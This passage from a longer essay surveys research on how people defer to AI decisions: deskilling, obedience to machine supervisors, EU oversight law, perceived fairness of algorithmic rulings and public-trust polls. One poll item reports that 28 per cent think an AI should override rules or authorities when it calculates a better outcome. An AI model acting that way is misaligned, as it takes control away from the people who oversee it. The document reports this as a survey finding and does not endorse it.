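Finally, people who stop making a judgment may lose the ability to make it. Shaw and Nave cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose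 skill, the loss would also make deference more reasonable. A caseworker who has not ranked a file on her own for two years may be right to doubt her judgment when it differs from the model's, and a new colleague who never learned to rank files has even less basis for disagreeing with the model.

By this point the office could restore every formal power the caseworkers ever had, and the override rate might hardly move.

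### Orders from a machine

People can obey an order without thinking it is correct, so experiments on advice are a poor guide to obedience. Researchers have studied obedience by putting a machine in the supervisor's place.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier and colleagues, 2013), 27 people renamed computer files by hand, a job designed to be so dull that they would want to stop. When they tried to, the supervisor urged them to continue. With a human supervisor, 86 per cent worked to the end of the 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent with a small humanoid robot. *Obedience to Robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used a version of Stanley Milgram's procedure, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person what appear to be electric shocks. Of the 40 participants, 90 per cent pressed all ten switches, and they obeyed a robot experimenter about as much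 as a human one. Both samples are very small, and in both studies participants may have been obeying the university that had installed the robot.

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) provides much stronger evidence, from four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. People followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI rather than a human, including in an experiment with real incentives, apparently in part because they attribute less of a mind to an AI.

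Machine supervisors can also have trouble enforcing rules. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had participants privately observe a random draw and report the number. Higher numbers earned more money, but anyone a check caught lying was penalized. When participants knew how the check worked, they cheated about equally whether the checker was a human or a machine. When they didn't know, they cheated more under the machine, and tended to either report honestly or lie as much as possible. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people feel less shame when they are caught by something that can't think badly of them.

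An AI that gave orders in its own name would therefore probably meet more refusals than a manager, at least when the orders were plainly wrong. But an organisation could instead have a manager read the AI's recommendation and issue it as an instruction. Employees would then hear it from someone with a mind, a reputation and a say in their promotion, and the resistance that Lanz and colleagues measured might disappear. Their experiments don't settle this, because they compared an AI supervisor with a human one. A direct test would have a manager pass on an AI's instruction and tell only some employees where it came from.

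Governments already have the conditions for such a relay. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* project asked for his prompts under freedom of information rules, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements could be sincere if the ministry doesn't count structuring his thoughts as official use. In small tests with the sort of prompts officials might write, AlgorithmWatch found that the name of the politician to be addressed could change the answer. In one example, replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed which policy the chatbot described as best supported by the evidence. AlgorithmWatch does not claim that ministers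 have handed their decisions over. But if a minister turned such an answer into an instruction, the civil servant who received it would be relying on the minister's authority. If officials had instead passed the answer up to the minister, each might have assumed that somebody lower down had weighed the alternatives.

A manager who passes on a machine's instructions may also feel less responsible. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes research in which people cheated more when they could delegate a task to an AI than when they did it themselves. Even among those who had to give the AI explicit rules, only about 75 per cent were honest. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, speaks of a "convenient moral distance". But the participants were giving instructions to a machine, not passing them on, so a manager might not feel the same distance.

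### The human whom the law requires

Lawmakers commonly respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that, because everyone assumes they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The vendor can say that its product only advises, the agency can say that a person decides, and when something goes wrong the blame falls on a caseworker who had four minutes for the file. By this argument, the signature on the housing office's letters does harm because it gives residents a reason to think the ranking is legitimate while doing almost nothing to control it.

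The evidence partly supports the objection that oversight fails because organisations do it badly. In their last experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. So people can learn to be more discriminating, but these participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and caseworkers don't find out within seconds whether they ranked a family correctly.

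A defender of oversight could also say that having a person there is useful for more than catching errors. An applicant can explain her situation to a caseworker, and a court can question the caseworker afterwards. This seems right, but only if the caseworker can change the result and sometimes does. Otherwise the applicant is explaining herself to someone who has no part in the decision.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Such reviews could become a formality too, as the council's vote on the software contract did. Still, the housing office would have had to declare in public that a model was going to rank applicants, and the councillors could have refused, so their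 approval would have counted as an authorisation in the sense used here.

European law requires more than naming a human overseer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For most systems, however, the article does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law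 can waive this for police and border authorities.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough. They point out that the Act puts most of the burden on AI providers, while the bias also depends on where and how people use the systems. A provider can install an override button, but the employer decides how many files a caseworker must clear each week. Another article of the Act does require employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to draw on research on how people work with AI, and want both providers and users of the systems to be accountable for the results.

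Those standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one of its reasons for amending the AI Act in July. The regulation kept the wording of Article 14 but postponed the date from which it applies. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as public benefits, hiring and policing. For high-risk AI in certain products that EU safety law regulates, it is now 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply to anyone. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

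Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The July regulation did not amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed, in a separate bill, to rewrite the article as a list of when organisations may use fully automated decisions.

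The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a human at the end of the process, the sort of arrangement Green objects to. European regulators and judges have narrowed this loophole. Data protection authorities advise that a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender then relied heavily on it to decide whether to grant a loan.

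A lawyer could argue from this that the housing office has been making solely automated decisions since about its third year, even though caseworkers sign the letters. The argument would depend on how the caseworkers work in practice, including how seldom they override the score. But an applicant would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and a named caseworker has written to tell her that her case has been considered.

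## Do people accept decisions that an AI makes about them?

The applicant at number thirty can't override the score. She can accept her place on the list, complain about it, or go home and wait. There are so few flats that most people in her position will be disappointed whoever does the ranking, and the office depends on them putting up with it. Some will do so without thinking the decision was rightful. Others will come to think it was, even though it went against them, and psychologists have a well-tested theory of why.

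### Why losing can feel fair

In 1984 Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police, the courts and the law, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their respect for these authorities depended more on how fairly they thought the authorities had treated them than on whether they got what they wanted. Tyler and others use the term "procedural justice" for the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, apart from the outcome.

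People judge a procedure partly by whether they had a chance to give their side, which researchers call voice. They want officials to treat them with respect, as people with rights and a point of view. They also want neutrality, which means going by the facts and applying the same rules to everyone. They try to work out the official's motives too, and are more forgiving of someone who seems to be trying to do right by them. When a procedure meets these expectations, people are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them and to think the authority was entitled to make it. These are findings about perceived legitimacy, and even a rigged procedure can seem legitimate to everyone who goes through it.

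Voice is the oddest of the four, because it can make a procedure seem fairer without influencing the decision. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley set students a work target. Students who could comment only after the experimenters had fixed the target still judged the procedure fairer than students who couldn't comment at all. One explanation is that listening to people shows them that they count. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) add in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people have to feel that someone really heard them. Speaking up can make the procedure seem less fair if they think it is unlikely to change anything.

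An AI can appear neutral more easily than most officials can, because it doesn't get tired or do favours for friends. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that the law might seem more impartial if computers took over some of judges' work. A model can learn prejudice from past decisions, but an applicant can't see that in the letter giving the decision.

An AI can also offer a kind of voice. A chatbot could take the applicant's statement at any hour, ask sensible follow-up questions and read her a summary, though the system's designers decide whether her statement affects the ranking. An AI can easily be polite too, and politeness may work even on people who know they are dealing with a machine. Chen and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which people rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating. Good motives are harder to supply,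 because the applicant may not believe that a model has any. She can then consider only the motives of the office that installed it.

Some critics think a machine can't give people a voice either. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges "cannot reproduce the feeling" of having somebody listen to your argument. Experiments can test this claim because it is about how people feel.

### Human and machine judges

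In September 2020, Chen and colleagues had 1,710 Americans each read one story in which a decision goes against a 25-year-old called John Smith. He is either refused a refund in arbitration for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, denied bail on a marijuana charge, or given the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker is either a human or an algorithm, and the story describes both as highly competent. John either gets a hearing or doesn't. With the algorithm, a hearing means speaking to a computer, which transcribes his words so that the algorithm can assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning is either easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to explain simply.

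Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and understandable reasoning by 0.31. The hearing raised ratings for both the algorithm and the human, which counts against The Nation's claim, although participants were judging John's hearing, not their own. About a quarter of them misremembered whether he'd had one, so the hearing's real effect may be somewhat larger.

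A hearing therefore makes up for about 64 per cent of the gap (0.30/0.47). If the effects simply add up, an algorithm with a hearing and understandable reasoning would score about 0.14 points higher than a human with neither. But a hearing would raise a human judge's score by about as much as the algorithm's, which would restore the gap. The experiment shows that a machine with a good procedure can seem as fair as a human with a poor one.

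Many public offices have a poor procedure for making decisions about people. Consider a housing office where nobody has time to talk to applicants and caseworkers rank the files without hearing from them. If the city added a chatbot that asked applicants about their circumstances, the procedure would probably seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons also makes public decisions seem fairer.

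In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues also looked for the source of the gap. It seemed to come mostly from beliefs that the algorithm was less accurate and less thorough, and to a lesser extent from a sense that it couldn't understand John or give him a voice. If this is right, the gap should shrink as people come to think of AI as accurate. In the published experiments on advice, doubts about AI's competence had already faded by the early 2020s.

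### Schedules, job interviews and money

People are less willing to choose an AI adviser when the task seems to call for personal attention. Min Kyung Lee found a similar pattern in how people judge decisions made about them. In her 2018 online experiment, participants read about a managerial decision made by either a human or an algorithm. Assigning work and setting schedules seemed to need mechanical skills, while hiring and evaluating staff seemed to need human ones. Participants thought the algorithm was as fair and trustworthy as the human at the mechanical tasks, but less fair at the human ones, partly because they believed it lacked intuition. Some also found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them.

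Lee also asked why people found the mechanical decisions fair. They attributed the human manager's fairness to the manager's authority, and the algorithm's to its efficiency and objectivity. This matters for the dispute over whether Weber's scheme needs a new type of authority for computers. If people accepted an algorithm's decisions only because of the organisation behind it, they should have given the same reason in both cases. Lee's participants seem to have had a separate reason to accept the algorithm, at least for routine work.

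The courtroom stories are harder to fit into this picture. Deciding whether a camera lens has a smudge on it is a largely mechanical task, while sentencing a man for manslaughter requires moral judgment, yet the fairness gap didn't differ significantly between them. The estimates are imprecise, however, and are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 0.65 points larger for sentencing to 0.25 points smaller. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) lists other experiments in which people thought AI decisions fairer than human ones, some in which they thought them less fair, and a few that found no difference. The kind of task probably matters, but sorting tasks into mechanical and human ones doesn't reliably predict which decision-maker people will consider fairer.

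In most of these experiments nobody gains or loses anything, but the economists Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan used real money. Their participants earned some income, which a decision-maker could then redistribute between them. More than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human as the decision-maker. Worries about human bias didn't explain the choice. But participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably than the algorithm's.

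People's ratings of a decision depended mostly on what they got from it and on their own idea of a fair split. They tolerated a split that differed from their ideal if it followed some recognisable principle, and objected strongly if it followed none. So people can choose a machine as their judge and still be less satisfied with its judgments. Even if the city's residents had voted to authorise a model to rank them, they might still object to the ranking, especially if they couldn't see any principle behind it.

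### A human with the last word

Organisations often have a machine propose a decision and a person approve it, and they rarely announce that a machine has decided alone. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich gave 572 members of a German online panel a text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. Some read that EU politicians had made the decision, some that an AI had made it, and some that an AI had proposed it and politicians had passed it. The table shows how much the ratings, on a five-point scale, differed from those for politicians alone.

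| What people rated | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness and suitability of the process | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Chance of reaching the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

In the right-hand column, only the first difference is statistically significant. People noticed that they would have less say if an AI drafted the budget, but they thought the process about as fair and accepted the result just as readily. They may have felt they had little to lose, since they rated the existing system only 1.90 out of 5 for letting citizens take part.

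Lünich and colleagues found the same pattern in the summer of 2022, when 1,205 Germans read about a plan for siting wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI picked suitable areas, and a regional authority made the final decision. People thought citizens had less influence in the AI version, by 0.23 points out of 5, but the two versions did not differ detectably in perceived fairness, expected success or acceptance. Part of that small difference may have nothing to do with AI, because a citizens' council is an unusually participatory way to plan a wind farm. Ordinary officials might have scored no better than the AI.

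Half of the participants also read a warning from Germany's economics minister that energy had become a weapon. The warning made no difference, perhaps because the war in Ukraine already had them thinking about gas supplies.

These results contrast with a German survey in which only about 15 per cent of people favoured using AI in political decisions. Lünich and colleagues suggest that people are sceptical of the general idea but more pragmatic about particular uses. If so, a government could lose a referendum on AI in politics and still meet little objection if it then introduced AI systems one at a time.

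In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a human has to review an algorithm's recommendation for people to see the decision as fair. They ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants saw decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation and had final authority, even if the human's scrutiny was minimal. Human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, perhaps because they have less trust in judges.

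The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. Green had argued that policies requiring human oversight have this effect, and these experiments are the most direct evidence for that part of his argument.

### Hearing people out before they lose

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept an outcome as legitimate when it isn't the one they wanted, as a rejected applicant might. Elections depend on it because every election leaves many people on the losing side.

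*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people accept a collective decision that goes against them. The AI interviewed people by voice for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work, but made no decisions. A language model then predicted how far each person would support three proposals, such as a $30-an-hour minimum wage. A display showed the interviewees as figures arranged from opposition to support, and users could click on a figure to hear that person talk. In the experiment, 181 American crowd-workers voted on the proposals. Some had done the interview, some saw the display, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

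Seeing the display raised people's trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of it by 0.77. It raised their willingness to abide by the outcome by only 0.34, and the evidence for that increase is weaker. The AI interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, which is further evidence that a machine can produce that feeling, but it had no clear effect on their trust in the outcome. Among people who had done the interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took the loss harder. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so this is only a hint, but it fits the older finding that giving people a voice can backfire when they conclude that it made no difference.

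The experimenters had staged all the results. To make everyone lose, they chose which interviewees each participant saw, so that average support in the display matched the outcome they were about to announce. The people and their voices were real. One participant described wondering whether the vote percentages were real, until hearing their own recording in the display convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The experimenters had good reasons for the deception, since they needed to study people who had lost, but an attractive and apparently transparent display still made people trust a result they had fixed in advance.

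### Who is inclined to grant authority to AI

Averages could hide a minority who would accept almost anything from a machine. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, looked for the traits of people who are inclined to grant AI authority, a tendency they call "algority". They surveyed 610 people in Italy between late 2022 and early 2024, starting with computer science students in Milan and recruiting others through the students' contacts. More than 60 per cent were under 26. In one question, participants imagined being tried for a crime they hadn't committed and chose between a judge, a jury, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, and humans who use such an AI. Other questions were about a job interview, a mortgage, a dating app, and whether to follow the navigation system or a friend's directions to her own house.

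General trust in automation was the strongest predictor, but still a weak one. Its correlation was 0.26 with willingness to let machines replace people and 0.18 with preferring AI in the criminal trial. Even the larger correlation means that trust accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in willingness. Milella and Cabitza consider the differences too small to matter much in practice. The correlations may be weak partly because the survey measured many of the attitudes with a single question each.

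In this sample, people who cared more about respect for authority were slightly less willing to have AI involved in their trial (−0.11). The effect is tiny, but one might have expected the opposite, that people who defer to officers and elders would also defer to machines.

So there is little sign of a distinct type of person who submits to machines. Experimenters' changes to the procedure generally had clearer effects than personality did, and an organisation can change its procedure much more easily than people's personalities.

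### A single decision about somebody else

The experiments agree most that decisions seem fairer when a human has the last word and when the person affected gets to speak. But most of them ask participants to judge an invented case, such as a bail hearing, whose outcome doesn't affect them. Experiments are also a small part of the research on attitudes to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, while 12.4 per cent used survey experiments.

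Participants also always know whether a person or an AI made the decision, because the comparison depends on it. The letter from the housing office doesn't mention a model, so an applicant can't judge the ranking more harshly because a model produced it. For this reason, the experiments probably exaggerate how much people would resist AI decisions. They may also understate resistance in another way, because people who suffer a real loss have more reason to ask questions.

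The measures are ambiguous too. Someone who agrees with the statement "I accept the decision" might think it's legitimate or just see no point in fighting it. Fairness ratings distinguish legitimacy from acquiescence better, but they don't show whether anyone would appeal, comply or vote differently.

Above all, participants usually judge only one decision, so their ratings reflect a first reaction to something unfamiliar. That reaction could soften or harden as people receive more decisions. Research on voice, the chance to be heard, gives one reason to expect it to soften. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note that people mind the lack of a hearing most where they expect to have one. Someone who first applies years after an office began ranking applicants with a model might never think to ask for a hearing, and so might miss it less than an applicant who remembers explaining her situation to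 a caseworker.

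## Do people already trust AI more than their officials?

Opinion polls can show roughly how people feel about AI after they have lived with it for a while. The best-known result is that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. It comes from Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project has run since early 2025. About every two months, some 1,000 people in around 70 countries spend half an hour online answering questions about AI and voting on one another's answers. Taken at face value, the result means that much of the world already trusts a commercial product more than its elected representatives.

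### Where the 58 per cent comes from

The 58 per cent figure is reported for three different claims. Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, 58 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to. The organisation's yearly index, *How the World Lives with AI*, reports that 58 per cent trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives. The organisation's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 58 per cent agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives.

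The first claim is probably the original, since it comes with a survey round, a sample size and a second figure for comparison. The second claim doesn't follow from it. If 58 per cent trust their chatbot and 28 per cent trust officials, then at least 30 per cent trust the chatbot and not the officials. But the two figures don't show how many people trust chatbots more, because people who trust both or neither can still trust one more than the other. That share could be well above or well below 58 per cent. The third claim looks like a mistake, because the organisation's other reports put agreement with that statement at 37 or 38 per cent.

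Even for the first claim, 58 per cent is the highest of several figures. The index also puts the share who trust chatbots at 55 per cent, and *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, another of the organisation's reports, gives 50 per cent across three pooled rounds.

The statement about better decisions matters more here because it is about deciding, not just helping. Only about 38 per cent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives, although the organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says the global public "consistently reported" this. The report also says that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. But even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and two rounds would have to differ by more than four points to rule out chance. In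 the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6 per cent agreed, so the rise seems to have been noise.

### Who answered

The participants come from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. According to Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, Prolific aims to match each region's share of the sample to its share of the world's population. If 8.5 per cent of the world's population lives in Southeast Asia, for example, 8.5 per cent of the sample should too. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country where it has plenty of participants, but otherwise anyone in the region can join until the places run out.

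These quotas give each region the correct share of participants, but those participants may not be representative of their region. For example, a sample can include the correct share of Africans even if most of them are young and live in cities with good internet. In its report on the ninth round, in which 67 per cent of participants were under 35, the organisation acknowledges that the survey is "not a nationally representative opinion poll". But its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* page describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

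A majority of respondents also used AI every day in the sixth round, in August 2025, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. A year later, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* put daily use among American adults at 27 per cent. People who use a chatbot every day have presumably found it helpful, and those who tried one and disliked it are less likely to answer questions about AI on Prolific.

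A better sample might still show high trust worldwide. Figures from the polling company Morning Consult in Laughlin (2026), *The AI Trust Report*, put net trust in ChatGPT (the share of people who trust it minus the share who don't) at 80 points in Nigeria, 72 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* also reports more trust in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Even an accurate global average will therefore look too high to American or Canadian readers. No standardised global data exist yet, according to Lau and Nugroho in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, but Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which is asking about AI in more than 140 countries, may provide better figures.

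### Better at deciding, but not wanted as the decider

The share of people who seem ready to hand decisions to AI depends heavily on the question. The table combines results from Global Dialogues and Rutgers with two other polls. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to compare AI with people who do various jobs professionally. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the answers of 1,496 likely U.S. voters under 40.

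| View | Source | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers should lose most of their power, and an advanced AI should control most policy | Rasmussen Reports | 41% |
| AI could make better decisions for me than my representatives | Collective Intelligence Project | 36.6% |
| An AI should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | Collective Intelligence Project | 28% |
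| AI is better than professionals at writing legislation | YouGov | 12% |
| AI should make the final call on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision | Rutgers | Under 10% |
| An AI should make my community's decisions on my behalf | Collective Intelligence Project | 3.7% |

Rasmussen ran its poll with StoppingSocialism.com, and the question's wording helps to explain the 41 per cent. Respondents were first told that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, then asked to suppose that AI continues to improve. They could support the proposal, oppose it or say they were not sure. The question behind the 3.7 per cent offered more choices. Nearly half of the participants (49.7 per cent) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Only 8.4 per cent wanted a human to decide for them. Much of the reluctance to let AI decide therefore seems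 to be reluctance to let anyone else decide.

The two results from the ninth round also show that people can think AI would decide better without wanting it to decide. At most about one in ten of those who thought so chose to have an AI make community decisions. When the organisation asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent still said that it should never set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent that it should never set a criminal sentence. Stone and Mittelstadt drew the same distinction with their example of the friend who is good with money. Americans answer similarly about medicine. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81 per cent wanted both a human and an AI to read their medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate, and 3 per cent wanted only the AI.

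### More use, less trust

Americans have a poor opinion of AI in general. In Morning Consult's survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026, 36 per cent said they did not trust AI at all, up from 27 per cent the previous August. Half wanted society to adopt it slowly or avoid it. YouGov found that 75 per cent wanted more regulation. While 47 per cent had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information, 32 per cent had that much trust in it to make unbiased decisions and 23 per cent to make ethical ones.

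Americans are using AI chatbots more, but their trust in leading AI brands has fallen since late 2025. Morning Consult found that the share who use chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands rose from about 6 points in early 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, which is still slightly higher than when the series began. Gizmodo (2026) describes a similar mixture in a March poll, in which 57 per cent said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, although the share who used it had risen from 48 to 56 per cent in about three months.

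The English-speaking countries are unusual, since trust in ChatGPT rose over the same year in most of the other countries that Morning Consult tracks. In Japan, the share of people using it grew by more than 15 points, and trust also rose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 per cent in a year, though anxiety also rose.

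### The tool and its maker

The apparent contradiction arises partly because pollsters ask about different things. People asked about "AI" may think of faked videos and lost jobs, the most common complaints about AI companies in Morning Consult's survey. When asked about their own chatbot, they may think instead of a letter it helped them write.

People also distinguish between a chatbot and the company that makes it. Agnew, the research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 56.6 per cent of participants trusted AI chatbots and 15.5 per cent distrusted them, while 34.6 per cent trusted AI companies and 36.9 per cent distrusted them. However, these figures come from slightly different questions. Participants rated chatbots on acting in their best interests and companies on doing "what is right", which is a harder standard for a business to meet.

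Morning Consult avoids this problem by asking about every brand in the same words, whether people trust it to do the right thing. In the United States, ChatGPT had a net trust of 18 points and its maker, OpenAI, about 9. That gap is much smaller than the one in Global Dialogues. Some of the gap may be due to familiarity, since 44 per cent of Americans had no opinion of OpenAI.

It may not make sense to trust a chatbot but not the company that makes it. The company decides how the chatbot answers and can change that overnight with an update. Someone who follows the chatbot's advice on how to vote is therefore relying on the company, even if she thinks it is untrustworthy. Trusting only the chatbot may be easier to defend if she checks its answers, because she is then trusting her own experience of it.

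### Compared with whom?

Trust in chatbots also looks high because surveys compare it with low trust in officials. In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, participants trusted family doctors most and chatbots next, with elected representatives and civil servants near the bottom. The organisation behind the survey has an "intuition" that people are responding to whatever they find reliable and responsive, and not necessarily handing moral authority to machines.

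The comparison is also unfair to officials, because a chatbot serves one user at a time, while an official has to weigh that user's interests against everyone else's. A caseworker who puts an applicant thirtieth on a housing list is not acting in that applicant's best interests, and with so few flats she shouldn't be. A chatbot that helps the applicant write a complaint more or less serves the applicant's interests. If the same model ranked the applications, it would have to disappoint most people too, and would lose the advantage that made it look trustworthy.

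*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a survey in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. Forty-three per cent were confident of better-tailored services, but only 35 per cent were confident of fair treatment, and 35 per cent were not confident of any of the six. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its AI. If distrust of officials made people prefer machines, we might expect the opposite, at least for machines that could replace those officials. People may instead assume that a government they distrust will use AI badly.

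Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46 per cent between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, which also suggests that some people may have been judging AI partly by who was in charge of it.

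Nor do people distrust officials at every task. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, report that in the median of 25 countries, 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. And American voters preferred politicians to AI in at least one direct comparison. Asked whose political information they found more trustworthy, 36 per cent chose the candidates' and 14 per cent the AI's, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

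### Approval, acquiescence or a complaint about politicians

Where trust and use rise together, as in Japan, the simplest explanation is that people approve of AI, though as a product they can stop using. Acquiescence fits the United States better. In a Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed Americans said their job requires them to use AI, and 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the survey report, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78.4 per cent felt they had little or no say in how companies and governments develop and regulate AI. People who feel this way may keep using AI without thinking that anyone has the right to impose it on them. They may also use it because it is convenient for tasks such as writing emails, which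 requires neither approval nor acquiescence.

Of the 37 or 38 per cent who think AI could decide better than their representatives, some probably think highly of AI. Others may think so little of their representatives that almost any replacement would seem an improvement. A pollster could distinguish these two explanations by asking half the sample about AI and the other half about a citizen chosen at random. If about as many people said the random citizen would decide better, the AI result would mainly reflect a low opinion of politicians. Support for AI based on that opinion could disappear quickly if people came to think better of their representatives.

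None of these polls measures whether people think AI has a right to decide. The closest result is that 28 per cent agreed that an AI should override rules or authorities for a better outcome, but they were judging what would be best in a hypothetical case. To measure perceived legitimacy, a poll could describe an applicant whom a housing office has ranked thirtieth and who has good reason to think the ranking is wrong. It could then ask whether the office is still entitled to hold her to it. Half of the respondents would read that a caseworker made the ranking, and half that a model did. If both halves gave similar answers, they would probably see the entitlement as the office's, whatever they thought of AI.

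## Do people come to accept an arrangement because it is already in place?

People may come to approve of the housing office's ranking because it works well, or simply because it is there. Two established psychological theories make opposite predictions about how people respond to losing a freedom.

Reactance is the motivation to resist when something threatens a freedom. Jack Brehm, who developed reactance theory, and his colleagues found in 1966 that people wanted a record more after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Rationalisation is coming to see an unwanted arrangement more favourably because one is stuck with it. People do something similar with their own choices, for instance when they think better of a purchase once they can't return it. System justification theory extends the idea to whole societies. It holds that people want to believe their society's social, economic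 and political arrangements are fair, and that this wish shapes their opinions even when the arrangements disadvantage them.

A caseworker who suddenly has to justify every override in writing might start overriding more often to show that she still can. Or she might decide that the requirement sensibly guards against favouritism and that she never much liked moving people up the queue.

### Certain and avoidable restrictions

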